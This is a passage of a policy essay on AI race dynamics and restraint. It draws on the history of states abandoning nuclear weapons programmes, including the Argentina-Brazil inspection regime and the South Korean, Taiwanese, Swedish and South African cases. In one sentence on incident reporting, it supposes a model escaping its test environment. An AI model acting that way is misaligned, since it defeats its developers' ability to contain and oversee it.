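Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues against the story that China is racing America to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He calls it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Some of these actors believe the story, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the government sees their work as vital to national security.

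Rendall and colleagues broadly agree. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find nothing in China's public behaviour that clearly shows a race to superintelligence. They add that America has repeatedly loosened its limits on advanced chip sales to China, which would be strange in a race for survival. They also fear that talk of a race could push China into one.

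Alibaba's roadmap is the best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it is a Chinese company's own statement of a goal it has backed with money. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies have also worked hard to copy American models, though any business trying to keep up with its competitors might do that.

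None of this shows that the Chinese government has adopted superintelligence as a goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Americans have claimed more about China's intentions than they know. But his argument is about a race for dominance, and the objection to restraint can hold without such a race. If China wanted AI only for its factories and hospitals, it might still keep improving its models while America held back, and could end up ahead without intending to race.

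### What Chinese experts say about slowing down

Gao Wen's remark that "development is paramount" is the clearest public rejection of a slowdown by someone who advises the Chinese government. He also told the Hong Kong forum that cooperation would speed up AI and that conflict would hurt both countries. He seems to want safety work that does not slow China's progress.

Gong Ke thinks evidence and the market should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with a stake in it. His model is civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and he wants to require developers to report incidents. The panel, which Xue Lan chaired, saw room to work with America, especially through the two governments' new channel for reporting AI incidents.

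The experts quoted in the Global Times are much more suspicious. They see both the American call to slow down and the American refusal to do so as ways of holding China back. "No company will actually slow down," Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi in September. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently paused some of their training briefly, so Ma misjudged a rival much as Americans had misjudged Soviet missiles.

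Another of the experts, Zhou Mi, said Americans always assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others. That is a fair description of Compton's reasoning in 1942, and of Ma's if he expects American companies to behave as he thinks any competitor would.

These statements are weak evidence of what China would do if America slowed down. None of these experts decides government policy, and a government open to a deal might not say so until it knew what it could get in return.

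Shared incident reports would give each side better evidence about the other's AI work than speeches do. A report that a model had escaped its test environment, for example, would reveal something about how capable the model was and how well its developer could control it. But a government could leave out its most sensitive projects, which its rival would most want to know about.

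## How many states gave up nuclear weapons programmes, and why

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of the existing four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Later in the news conference he said there might be as many as 25 during the 1970s, as Gard (2012) recounts in *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built a small arsenal, and is the only country to have entirely dismantled one, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*.

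Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress the danger. Only six more states have built the bomb in the six decades since. *The Next 50 Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Institute for International Science and Technology Policy, 2019) says that predictions of how nuclear weapons would spread have never been accurate. But a failed forecast is weak evidence of restraint, because many of the countries that worried American officials may never have wanted a bomb. The number of states that took some step towards one is a better measure.

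### How the definitions change the total

The political scientist Philipp Bleek has compiled one of the main datasets. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), he reports that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. In another summary of the paper, the number that launched programmes is 16.

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on Bleek's data, defines similar categories:

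- **Considering.** Leaders examine whether they could and should try to get the bomb, or improve their ability to build one, without a dedicated programme.
- **Pursuing.** The country has an active programme to acquire the bomb, or to be able to build one at short notice.
- **Possessing.** The country has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver. It need not have tested one.

About two thirds of the states that explored the bomb never acquired it, but ten of the 16 or 17 that launched a programme did. Whether restraint looks common therefore depends on whether one counts every state that explored the bomb or only those determined enough to launch a programme. Neither figure counts Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as states that gave up the bomb, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their territory.

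"Never acquired" also includes states that have not clearly stopped their programmes, such as Iran. Ariel Levite's 2002 article *Never Say Never Again* studies nuclear reversal, a state's decision to stop or dismantle a programme it had begun. He distinguishes it from hedging, in which a state keeps the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly, and warns that some states may abandon their restraint. A hedging state does most of the research without building a weapon.

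### How many of them had a rival

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, list 31 programmes in 27 states. The list includes states that only explored the bomb, but leaves out Indonesia, which announced that it wanted one but does not appear to have considered any investment. Ten of the 27 states acquired the bomb, and two, Iran and Syria, had programmes with no end date. The table shows the other 15.

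An adversary here is a country that the state saw as a direct threat serious enough to justify nuclear weapons. Strength compares the state with its adversaries on an index of military, industrial and demographic resources, so 0.5 means the state was half as strong as its adversaries. For states that stopped twice, the last three columns describe the second time.

| State | Programme ended | Adversaries | Did an adversary have the bomb? | Nuclear-armed ally | Strength |
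|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 1993 | Libya, Morocco | No | None | 0.82 |
| Argentina | 1990 | None | – | – | – |
| Australia | 1961, 1972 | China, and at first Indonesia | Yes | US | 0.07 |
| Brazil | 1990 | None | – | – | – |
| Egypt | 1967 | Israel | Yes | USSR (informal) | 4.45 |
| Iraq | 1991 | Iran, Israel, US | Yes | None | 0.07 |
| Italy | 1958 | USSR | Yes | US | 0.11 |
| Libya | 2003 | US | Yes | None | 0.01 |
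| Romania | 1993 | None | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 1976 | North Korea | No, but its allies did | US | 1.65 |
| Sweden | 1969 | USSR | Yes | US (informal) | 0.02 |
| Switzerland | 1969 | USSR | Yes | None | 0.01 |
| Taiwan | 1977, 1988 | China | Yes | US (informal) | 0.07 |
| West Germany | 1958 | USSR | Yes | US, UK | 0.22 |
| Yugoslavia | 1961, 1987 | USSR | Yes | None | 0.03 |

Twelve of the 15 states had an adversary, and 11 had one in their own region. Ten had a nuclear-armed adversary when they stopped. The count of states with an adversary would be higher if it included Argentina and Brazil, which many accounts treat as rivals, but Monteiro and Debs find little evidence that either wanted the bomb because of the other.

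Not all of these states chose to hold back. Iraq's programme ended with its defeat in the Gulf War, and Egypt cancelled its nuclear projects after the Six Day War badly damaged its economy. Excluding those two, ten of the remaining 13 states had an adversary, and eight had a nuclear-armed one.

Some states restarted their programmes after stopping. Australia, Taiwan and Yugoslavia each did so after six to 13 years, then stopped again. Iran stopped in 1978 and restarted in 1984.

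### The states that followed their rivals

The same data also contain strong evidence for the objection that rivals do not hold back. All ten states that acquired the bomb had an adversary, and seven of them acquired it after an adversary had done so. The best-known sequence runs from the United States to Pakistan, with test dates from Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*:

1. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949.
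2. China decided to build one after American nuclear threats in the 1950s, and tested it in 1964.
3. India, which saw China as a threat, tested a device in 1974.
4. Pakistan, which saw India as a threat, tested in 1998. Monteiro and Debs think it already had a bomb by 1990.

These were some of the most intense rivalries of the last century, and in each one the state that was behind built the bomb. Anyone who cites the states that gave up their programmes as evidence that restraint is feasible has to explain why those that were behind in these rivalries kept going.

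Among states with nuclear weapons programmes that faced a nuclear-armed adversary, seven built the bomb and ten stopped. This shows that rivals sometimes hold back, but also that one state's bomb often leads a rival to build its own.

The dates complicate the idea of a simple chain in which each country's test started the next country's programme. Monteiro and Debs date India's programme from 1954, ten years before China's test, and Pakistan's from 1972, two years before India's test. The tests cannot have started these programmes, although they may have kept them going. According to Jo and Gartzke's codebook, India also waited until the late 1980s to make weapons, even though its 1974 test had shown that it could.

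Other countries did start programmes because a rival had or was seeking a bomb, but they never built one. China's test led Taiwan to begin work and Australia to resume it. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, learned in 1959 that Israel was pursuing a bomb, he insisted that Egypt get one, whatever it took. A rival's progress therefore seems to explain why states start programmes better than it predicts which of them will build a bomb.

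*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* calls policymakers' belief that one state's nuclear weapons would lead its rivals to build their own a partly self-defeating prophecy, because it led policymakers to put pressure on the states they expected to go next. If so, the record does not show what those rivals would have done without outside pressure.

### Why states stop

In a 1996 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan described a near-consensus that states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in any other way. He thought this explanation was inadequate and proposed that domestic politics and norms also matter. Other researchers have since developed each of these explanations, which lead to different predictions about a state whose rival stays dangerous.

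| Explanation | Why a state stops | What it predicts if the rival stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Security and alliances (Debs and Monteiro) | It no longer needs the bomb, or fears an attack before it is finished | It stops only if an ally protects it well or it is too vulnerable to finish |
| Domestic coalitions (Etel Solingen) | Its leaders depend on trade and foreign investment | It can stop if its leaders would lose more from isolation |
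| Leaders' beliefs (Jacques Hymans) | Its leader lacks the mixture of fear and national pride that makes the bomb attractive | It can stop, but a new leader may start again |
| Norms and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (Maria Rost Rublee) | Its leaders come to see the bomb as illegitimate | It can stop, and should find it harder to start again |
| Pressure from a patron (Gene Gerzhoy) | A protector threatens to withdraw its support | It stops if it depends on the protector, and probably not otherwise |

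The security explanation works well for the states that built the bomb, since all of them had an adversary, but threats alone cannot explain why 12 other states with adversaries stopped. Arms Control Wonk's *War and Proliferation* (2011) makes a similar point about Sagan's argument, that security matters greatly but does not explain how states in dangerous regions behave.

Having an ally does not explain the difference by itself. Seven of the 12 states that stopped despite an adversary had a nuclear-armed ally, but so did eight of the ten that built the bomb, all except the United States and the Soviet Union. The difference may depend on whether a state trusts its ally and what the ally demands in return. Taiwan, for example, sped up its first programme when the United States began to improve relations with China.

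Debs and Monteiro (2016) add in *Nuclear Politics* that a state much weaker than its adversary may badly want the bomb but expect to be attacked before it can finish building one. An ally strong enough to deter that attack, but not reliable enough to replace a bomb, can therefore make it easier for the weak state to build one. This helps to explain why some states with allies built nuclear weapons while others gave up their programmes. The book groups its cases by how close each state was to its allies.

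It is hard to tell whether a state gave up its programme because of an ally's pressure or its protection, because the same ally usually provides both. Gerzhoy argues that the United States stopped West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons by making American protection depend on German restraint. Levite also gives the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear states, saying it created a political climate that encouraged others to hold back. Neither pressure from a protector nor the protection itself would work on a great power that has no protector.

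Solingen compares East Asia, where many governments tied their survival to exports, with the Middle East, where more of them relied on protected industries and nationalism. Under her theory, a state can have its own reasons to give up a nuclear weapons programme, whatever its rival does. But governments that seek foreign trade also tend to seek good relations with America, so an analyst may not be able to tell whether they stopped for economic reasons or because of American pressure.

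According to Hymans, few leaders are both frightened enough of an enemy and proud enough of their nation to decide to build nuclear weapons. This would explain why so many states explored the bomb without building it. If he is right, though, an election or a coup could end a state's restraint by bringing such a leader to power.

Norms probably had less influence at first than they do now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968. Of the 19 programmes that Monteiro and Debs list as ending without a bomb, five ended before that year. In its early years the treaty was "more signal than barrier", according to an article on Bunk, a history website. It lacked effective verification, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out while they had active programmes. Four of those six went on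 to build the bomb. That could be because the treaty restrained its members, or because the states that most wanted the bomb refused to sign.

### Whether the states that stopped were easier cases

The states that stopped may have wanted the bomb less than those that built it. Exploring the option costs little, and some programmes were short or half-hearted. The table includes Italy and West Germany for work that lasted from 1957 to 1958. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) lists nuclear weapons in some countries as a plausible example of a technology that people gave up despite a strong incentive to build it, but AI Impacts had not investigated the example.

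A state's ability to build the bomb matters too. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) finds that states are more likely to get nuclear weapons if a more advanced nuclear state gives them sensitive help. A state without such help might stop because it is failing, and present this as a principled choice. But Mattiacci and Jones find that states with more of the necessary technology are more likely not only to pursue and acquire the bomb, but also to give up a programme. This suggests that states don't stop only when they are unable to succeed.

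In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas warns that people looking back at an abandoned technology often wrongly assume that it was never feasible, and that its developers would have raced if they had thought they had a chance. He estimates that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Such counts also omit the restraint of states that could have built a bomb and had reason to want one, but never began.

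The data are also uncertain. Governments hide their programmes, and *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, a later review by Sagan, stresses doubts about whether the records are accurate and complete. Bleek (2010), in *Why Do States Proliferate?*, argues for using statistics to forecast which states will seek the bomb, and Müller and Schmidt also study the question quantitatively. But with about 30 states to study, reclassifying two or three could change a result.

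The two groups appear to differ most clearly in the strength column. Eight of the 12 states that stopped despite an adversary scored 0.11 or less, while none of the ten that built the bomb scored below 0.13. This dividing line is somewhat arbitrary because it was chosen after looking at the results, but the pattern fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that much weaker states fear being attacked before they can finish a bomb.

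The remaining four states were not so much weaker than their adversaries when they stopped. West Germany and South Korea had formal American protection, and Egypt had just lost a war. The fourth, Algeria, is the only state in the table that stopped while close in strength to its adversaries and without a nuclear-armed ally. Two great powers in a close race would be more like Algeria on these measures than like Switzerland or Taiwan, but Algeria's adversaries did not have nuclear weapons.

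## Argentina and Brazil: two rivals that stopped together

Most states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes did so alone, but Argentina and Brazil did it together. In 1980 both were hiding nuclear plants, and by the end of 1992 each was letting the other's engineers inspect them. For most of that time no outside body could enforce their agreements, so the case is a useful test of the claim that rivals cannot restrain themselves by agreement.

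### Secret plants under military rule

By 1976 generals governed both countries, and each army had plans for a war with the other. Argentina planned to avoid building roads and bridges near the border that invading Brazilian troops could use. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wanted his country's strategy to "admit the hypothesis of a continental war involving Argentina", according to MercoPress (2013). He also feared that Brazil would fall behind in nuclear technology, perhaps even in the "military field". The two governments' worst quarrel was over Itaipu, a huge dam that Brazil was building with Paraguay, 17 kilometres upstream of the Argentine border.

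Both governments refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought protected the privileges of states that already had the bomb. A 1978 American law then cut off nuclear exports to countries that would not open all their facilities to international inspection. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*, describe how both countries responded by developing the technology themselves, partly in secret:

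- **Enrichment** raises the proportion of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels reactors, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb. Argentina approved a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in 1978. Brazil began its own "parallel" programme in 1979, with separate army, navy and air force laboratories.
- **Reprocessing** extracts plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel. Argentina began building a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

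Neither country came close to having a weapon. Pilcaniyeu was a pilot plant, and a Brazilian diplomat who studied it concluded that it lacked the electricity to enrich uranium on a significant scale. Argentina suspended construction at Ezeiza in 1990 after technical and financial trouble, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The CIA reported that neither country had a nuclear weapons programme.

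Some Brazilian officers did want a bomb, however. The air force drilled deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, that looked suitable for a nuclear test. In 1990 a Brazilian minister revealed that the armed forces had given the president a 50-page plan for a weapons programme. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor, 2015) acknowledges that documents about Brazil's programme are still scarce. Historians may therefore have underestimated how far these plans went.

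### From the dam to the first agreement

Officials drafted a nuclear cooperation agreement four times between 1967 and 1979, and each attempt failed. Geisel ruled out progress until the two countries had settled the dispute over the dam.

In 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, proposed that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's facilities. Brazil dismissed the idea at once, but Argentine officials kept returning to it, according to Americas Quarterly (2015).

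The two governments settled the dam dispute in October 1979. Seven months later João Figueiredo became the first Brazilian president to visit Argentina since 1935, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the Argentine dictator, Jorge Videla. The agreement gave their nuclear experts a reason to meet and exchange information, though neither country promised not to build a bomb.

In November 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. It had already told Brazil's president, Figueiredo, in a private letter, and he replied with congratulations. The competition continued, and Brazil's nuclear establishment worked harder on its own enrichment programme, but the letter showed that Argentina wanted to avoid alarming its neighbour.

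### From declarations to visits

In 1984 a Brazilian diplomat unofficially suggested that Brazil and Argentina renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina's new civilian president, Raúl Alfonsín, liked the idea, but other parts of the Brazilian government opposed it, and the diplomats had to withdraw it. Argentina proposed mutual inspections in 1985, and Brazil put off a decision.

Suspicion grew that autumn. Newspapers reported that Brazil's army minister favoured building a bomb, and the Argentine ambassador asked for an explanation. In October a Brazilian military aircraft left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice.

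A month later Alfonsín met Brazil's new civilian president, José Sarney, at Foz do Iguaçu, and they declared their nuclear programmes exclusively peaceful. Brazil again declined mutual inspections but agreed to a joint working group. Alfonsín also visited the Itaipu dam with Sarney to show that the old dispute was over.

In August 1986 a Brazilian newspaper revealed the Cachimbo shafts. Brazil told Argentina that they were for storing nuclear waste, and denied until 1990 that it had built a nuclear test site. An Argentine nuclear official later recalled "some bewilderment" but no sign that a test was near. Alfonsín's government decided not to make a public fuss.

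Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited Brazil's president, José Sarney, to the uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu that had worried Brazil, and Sarney went in July 1987. That September, Sarney sent an envoy to tell Alfonsín that Brazil had also learned to enrich uranium, before announcing it to the world. Alfonsín visited Brazil's enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988, and Sarney visited Argentina's nuclear site at Ezeiza that November. The two countries' nuclear working group became a permanent committee that met every 120 days, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*.

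The envoy, Rubens Ricupero, thought Brazil's success made further agreement easier. He compared it to tying a game, because Brazilian nuclear officials could then accept a freeze without being stuck in second place. In Roussel and colleagues' model of AI, by contrast, evenly matched rivals are the most likely to race. The difference is probably that neither Argentina nor Brazil expected a small lead in enrichment to give it a decisive advantage.

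### From visits to inspections

Cooperation went further after both countries elected new presidents in 1989, although some foreign observers had feared it would end. In September 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly sealed one of the Cachimbo shafts. He then told the United Nations that Brazil renounced nuclear explosions even for peaceful purposes, such as excavation.

In November Collor and Carlos Menem, his Argentine counterpart, agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material and on mutual inspections. On 18 July 1991 their governments promised not to make, test or acquire any nuclear explosive, and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to run the system.

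In December 1991 the two countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Both countries joined Latin America's treaty against nuclear weapons in 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. They had refused that treaty for decades and joined only after they had begun inspecting each other.

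### How ABACC works

ABACC checks each country's records of its nuclear material against what is in its facilities. Argentine experts inspect Brazilian plants, and Brazilian experts inspect Argentine ones. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) explains that most of these experts normally work in their own country's nuclear industry, so they know the technology well. The inspectors weigh material, measure it with instruments and take samples, which a laboratory in the other country may analyse. Cameras record some facilities between visits. ABACC coordinates its inspections with the IAEA, whose inspectors also visit.

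ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections that year and 61 visits to verify the design of facilities. Inspectors spent 387 days on this work in Brazil and 156 in Argentina, probably because Brazil's enrichment plants need closer attention. They found no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. Dunlap puts ABACC's annual budget at about $5 million, which the two countries split equally.

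Inspections let each government check the other's nuclear material instead of relying on a promise. In 1985 Argentina had to trust both Sarney's sincerity and his control over his armed forces, and the Cachimbo shafts gave it reason to doubt at least his control. An inspector does not have to judge either. If inspections are frequent enough, the other country learns that enriched uranium is missing before anybody can turn it into a weapon. The checks also continue when a president who has built up trust leaves office.

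Mutual inspection also suited the two governments because both resented the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal. Each gave up as much secrecy as the other, and to a neighbour rather than a nuclear power. But two countries that inspect only each other could agree to overlook cheating, so outsiders have good reason to want the IAEA to inspect them too. Checking declared material also cannot, by itself, uncover a secret plant.

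### Why they stopped

Military rulers started the process by settling the dam dispute and signing the 1980 agreement, but civilian government helps explain why cooperation went so far. Alfonsín wanted good relations with Brazil partly to strengthen civilian control at home, and Sarney used the visits to assert his authority over the armed forces. Witnesses told Mallea and colleagues that Tancredo Neves, who died before taking office as Brazil's president in 1985, would probably have moved more slowly than Sarney.

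The evidence is strongest for the settlement of the dam dispute. Four attempts at an agreement failed while the dispute continued, and one succeeded seven months after it ended. The settlement removed an obstacle that Geisel had openly named, though it did not make either country want inspections.

Economic crisis made large nuclear programmes hard to afford. Spektor points out that finance ministries in both countries also thought the programmes discouraged foreign investment. But Brazil enriched uranium in the middle of its crisis, and a government that is short of money can cut a programme without letting its neighbour inspect it. Lack of money therefore explains why the two countries scaled back their nuclear ambitions better than it explains why they created ABACC, their joint inspection agency.

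In 1982, two years after the first agreement, Britain defeated Argentina in the Falklands War. The defeat discredited the generals and led to Alfonsín's election, but it also gave Argentina a new reason to want a bomb. Some Argentine officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help their country gain control of the islands. Brazil supported Argentina's claim and represented its interests in London after the war, which probably made the two governments friendlier.

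American pressure had contradictory effects. The United States cut off nuclear exports, which encouraged both countries to build the secret plants it feared. The cutoff also gave them a shared grievance, and their nuclear officials began to cooperate partly to resist American pressure. American diplomats later supported mutual inspections, and the United States helped pay for training. No single theory of why states give up nuclear programmes explains all of this.

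### Whether they were really nuclear rivals

The most serious objection to using this case as a model for AI is that Argentina and Brazil had little to fear from each other's nuclear programmes. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes "a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear rivalry". Spektor finds that nobody on either side seems to have seriously feared that the other would get the bomb. Monteiro and Debs also list no adversary for either country.

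Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said at ABACC's 30th anniversary that it "helped end a potential disastrous nuclear arms race". The historians have better evidence, however, because they have read the two governments' secret correspondence. But they also rely on the memories of retired diplomats, and Mallea and colleagues admit that these diplomats had reasons to make the process sound smoother than it was. The overflights and the war plans show that there was some real suspicion.

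Both countries were still years away from a weapon, so neither gave up one that it had nearly finished. Each could also be patient. If Argentina had learned in 1986 that Brazil was working on a bomb, it would have had years to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's ability to respond in time sustains restraint.

Neither government thought its survival was at stake. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978 and later fought Britain, so Brazil was not its most urgent worry. We can therefore learn little from the case about how a government would behave if it believed that nothing would matter after its rival won, as Bessent believes about China and AI.

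The case still shows that a rival that refuses inspections may later accept them. Brazil refused them in 1977 and again in 1985, but agreed to them in 1990. The two governments began with small steps, such as a private letter or a visit, which made the next step less risky. Brazil gave a deliberately false account of its test shafts, but Argentina continued with the process anyway. The resulting agreement has lasted for more than 30 years.

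The restraint was also narrow. Both countries gave up nuclear explosives but kept their reactors, and both can still enrich uranium. An agreement to abandon nuclear technology would have been much harder to reach, because both governments saw that technology as a national right.

One of ABACC's directors told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and technicians and then spread to political leaders. ABACC was not created until 11 years after the first nuclear agreement and 14 years after Findley's proposal. Countries whose AI systems are only months apart may not have that long, so they would need to start exchanging information and visits well before they were ready to agree on limits.

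## States that stopped while their rivals stayed armed or hostile

Argentina and Brazil stopped their nuclear weapons programmes together, and each could inspect the other. South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden gave up theirs while the countries they feared gave up nothing in return, and South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built. The cases of South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden show that competition does not always make restraint impossible, but these three may have stopped for reasons that would not apply to a leading power such as the United States.

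### South Korea

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers stationed in South Korea. North Korea had no nuclear weapons, but it had invaded the South in 1950, and its allies China and the Soviet Union were nuclear powers. South Korea's authoritarian president, Park Chung-hee, began to doubt that America would defend his country, and started a secret nuclear weapons programme called Project 890. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) tells the story from declassified American documents.

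South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France to get plutonium. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms in a year of continuous operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. Park reportedly told Korean journalists that he wanted bombs by 1977. American intelligence first thought South Korea could build a bomb by 1980, and a January 1975 study estimated that it could do so within ten years.

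The threats against Park recorded in Burr's collection of documents, which ends in December 1975, were mainly about nuclear power, though people often say that America stopped him by threatening the alliance. Ambassador Richard Sneider warned that South Korea was risking an American loan for a new reactor, and perhaps all future American help with nuclear energy. Canada, which was also selling reactors to South Korea, used the sale to press Park to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he did so in April 1975. France said it would accept cancellation if South Korea compensated the French company.

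South Korean officials resisted for months, saying the plant was for research and asking why Japan could have a much larger one. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*. The CIA thought he gave up the plant to reduce friction with the United States. So fear for the alliance probably influenced him, even if American diplomats first threatened something smaller.

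South Korea did not stop completely in 1976. The Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* says some activity continued, and *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) reports that a later government closed the weapons and missile institutes in 1982. Instead of a bomb, South Korea relied on American troops and the American nuclear umbrella, a promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary.

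Some scholars think Park was always willing to stop and held out for better terms, according to *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*. If they are right, the programme was partly a bargaining chip, and the case is weaker evidence that a state will give up a weapon it badly wants.

### Taiwan

China, which claims Taiwan, tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and Taiwan soon began a secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1974 the CIA judged that Taiwan would be able to make a nuclear device in about five years. Under international pressure, Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess nuclear fuel, but it broke the promise, according to the Taipei Times (1999).

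American officials kept pressing Taiwan over its nuclear weapons programme, which stopped for a time in 1977. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, observes that even an ally so dependent on America tried hard to resist and kept American officials unsure what it was doing.

American protection then weakened. The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. It kept selling Taiwan weapons but no longer promised to fight for it. Taiwan resumed its nuclear work in the 1980s.

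This time the CIA had an informer, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, one of Taiwan's most senior nuclear engineers. He defected in January 1988 after passing on the details of the programme, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. By one later estimate, Taiwan was then only a year or two from a deliverable weapon. By March, under American pressure, Taiwan had shut down a reactor and stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

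Taiwanese still disagree about Chang Hsien-yi's defection. Chang Jung-feng, who worked on national security for a former president, told reporters that it was a betrayal and left Taiwan without an important deterrent. Chang Hsien-yi said he had feared that "politically ambitious" people would use nuclear weapons and harm Taiwan, according to the Taipei Times (2017). China has not invaded in the decades since, but it has become far stronger, so Taiwan depends more on American help than it did then.

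Taiwan's case is good evidence that a state can stop when it is close to a nuclear bomb and its rival already has one, but it gives little reason to think a promise to stop is enough. Taiwan broke its promise while an ally was watching it closely, and it was caught largely because a man inside the programme worked for the CIA. An agreement to limit AI could not count on having such an informant.

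### Sweden

Sweden was officially neutral and had no treaty with a nuclear power, although the Soviet Union lay just across the Baltic. It began nuclear weapons research in 1945. By 1968 it could have produced weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010).

*Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole, 1994) dates the start of Sweden's retreat from nuclear weapons to the mid-1960s. Sweden formalized this on 19 August 1968 by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the night of 20 August, Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia. Sweden still ratified the treaty in 1970, so it did not stop because the Soviet Union had become less threatening.

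Jonter attributes the decision to growing public opposition to nuclear weapons, conflict between the weapons plans and the civilian nuclear programme, American discouragement, and stronger international norms against the bomb. Swedish leaders also came to doubt that a bomb would make the country safer. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says the government and the armed forces concluded that a bomb would probably attract the Soviet Union's attention and make the region more dangerous.

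This makes Sweden the best of the four cases for the view that a state can hold back out of self-interest. A small arsenal might have given Soviet commanders a reason to strike Sweden early in a war that they would otherwise have fought elsewhere. If Swedish leaders believed that, they had a reason not to build the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. Their position was more like Grace's suicide race than her arms race.

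But Sweden may have had a protector. Bergenäs reports that some analysts believe Sweden reached a deal with the United States for protection under the American nuclear umbrella. Even without a deal, Swedes could hope that America would not let the Soviet Union seize a country next to Norway, a NATO member. Sweden is therefore only a partial exception to the pattern of protected states. It had less reason than South Korea to fear punishment by an ally, but it could still expect some help.

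Switzerland and Yugoslavia may be better exceptions, since both faced the Soviet Union without a nuclear-armed ally. But all three countries were far too weak to win a nuclear arms race against the Soviet Union, whereas the United States and China can each hope to lead in AI.

Sweden's restraint has lasted more than half a century. When reports suggested in 2025 that it might restart its nuclear weapons programme, its top general said there was no plan to do so (Allen, 2025, *Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Sweden sought formal protection rather than nuclear weapons, and it joined NATO in 2024.

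### South Africa

South Africa had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, and a seventh partly built. Each finished bomb held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would probably have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A modified Buccaneer bomber could have carried them, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. De Klerk ordered the bombs destroyed on 26 February 1990, but did not tell parliament about them until March 1993.

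South Africa's government had feared Soviet influence in southern Africa, and above all the Cuban troops in neighbouring Angola. De Klerk said the government never meant to use the bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*, it would have secretly revealed them to one or more great powers, such as the United States, if the situation became serious enough. Those powers might then have stepped in to prevent the bombs' use. For South Africa, the bomb may partly have been a way to get the protection that South Korea already had.

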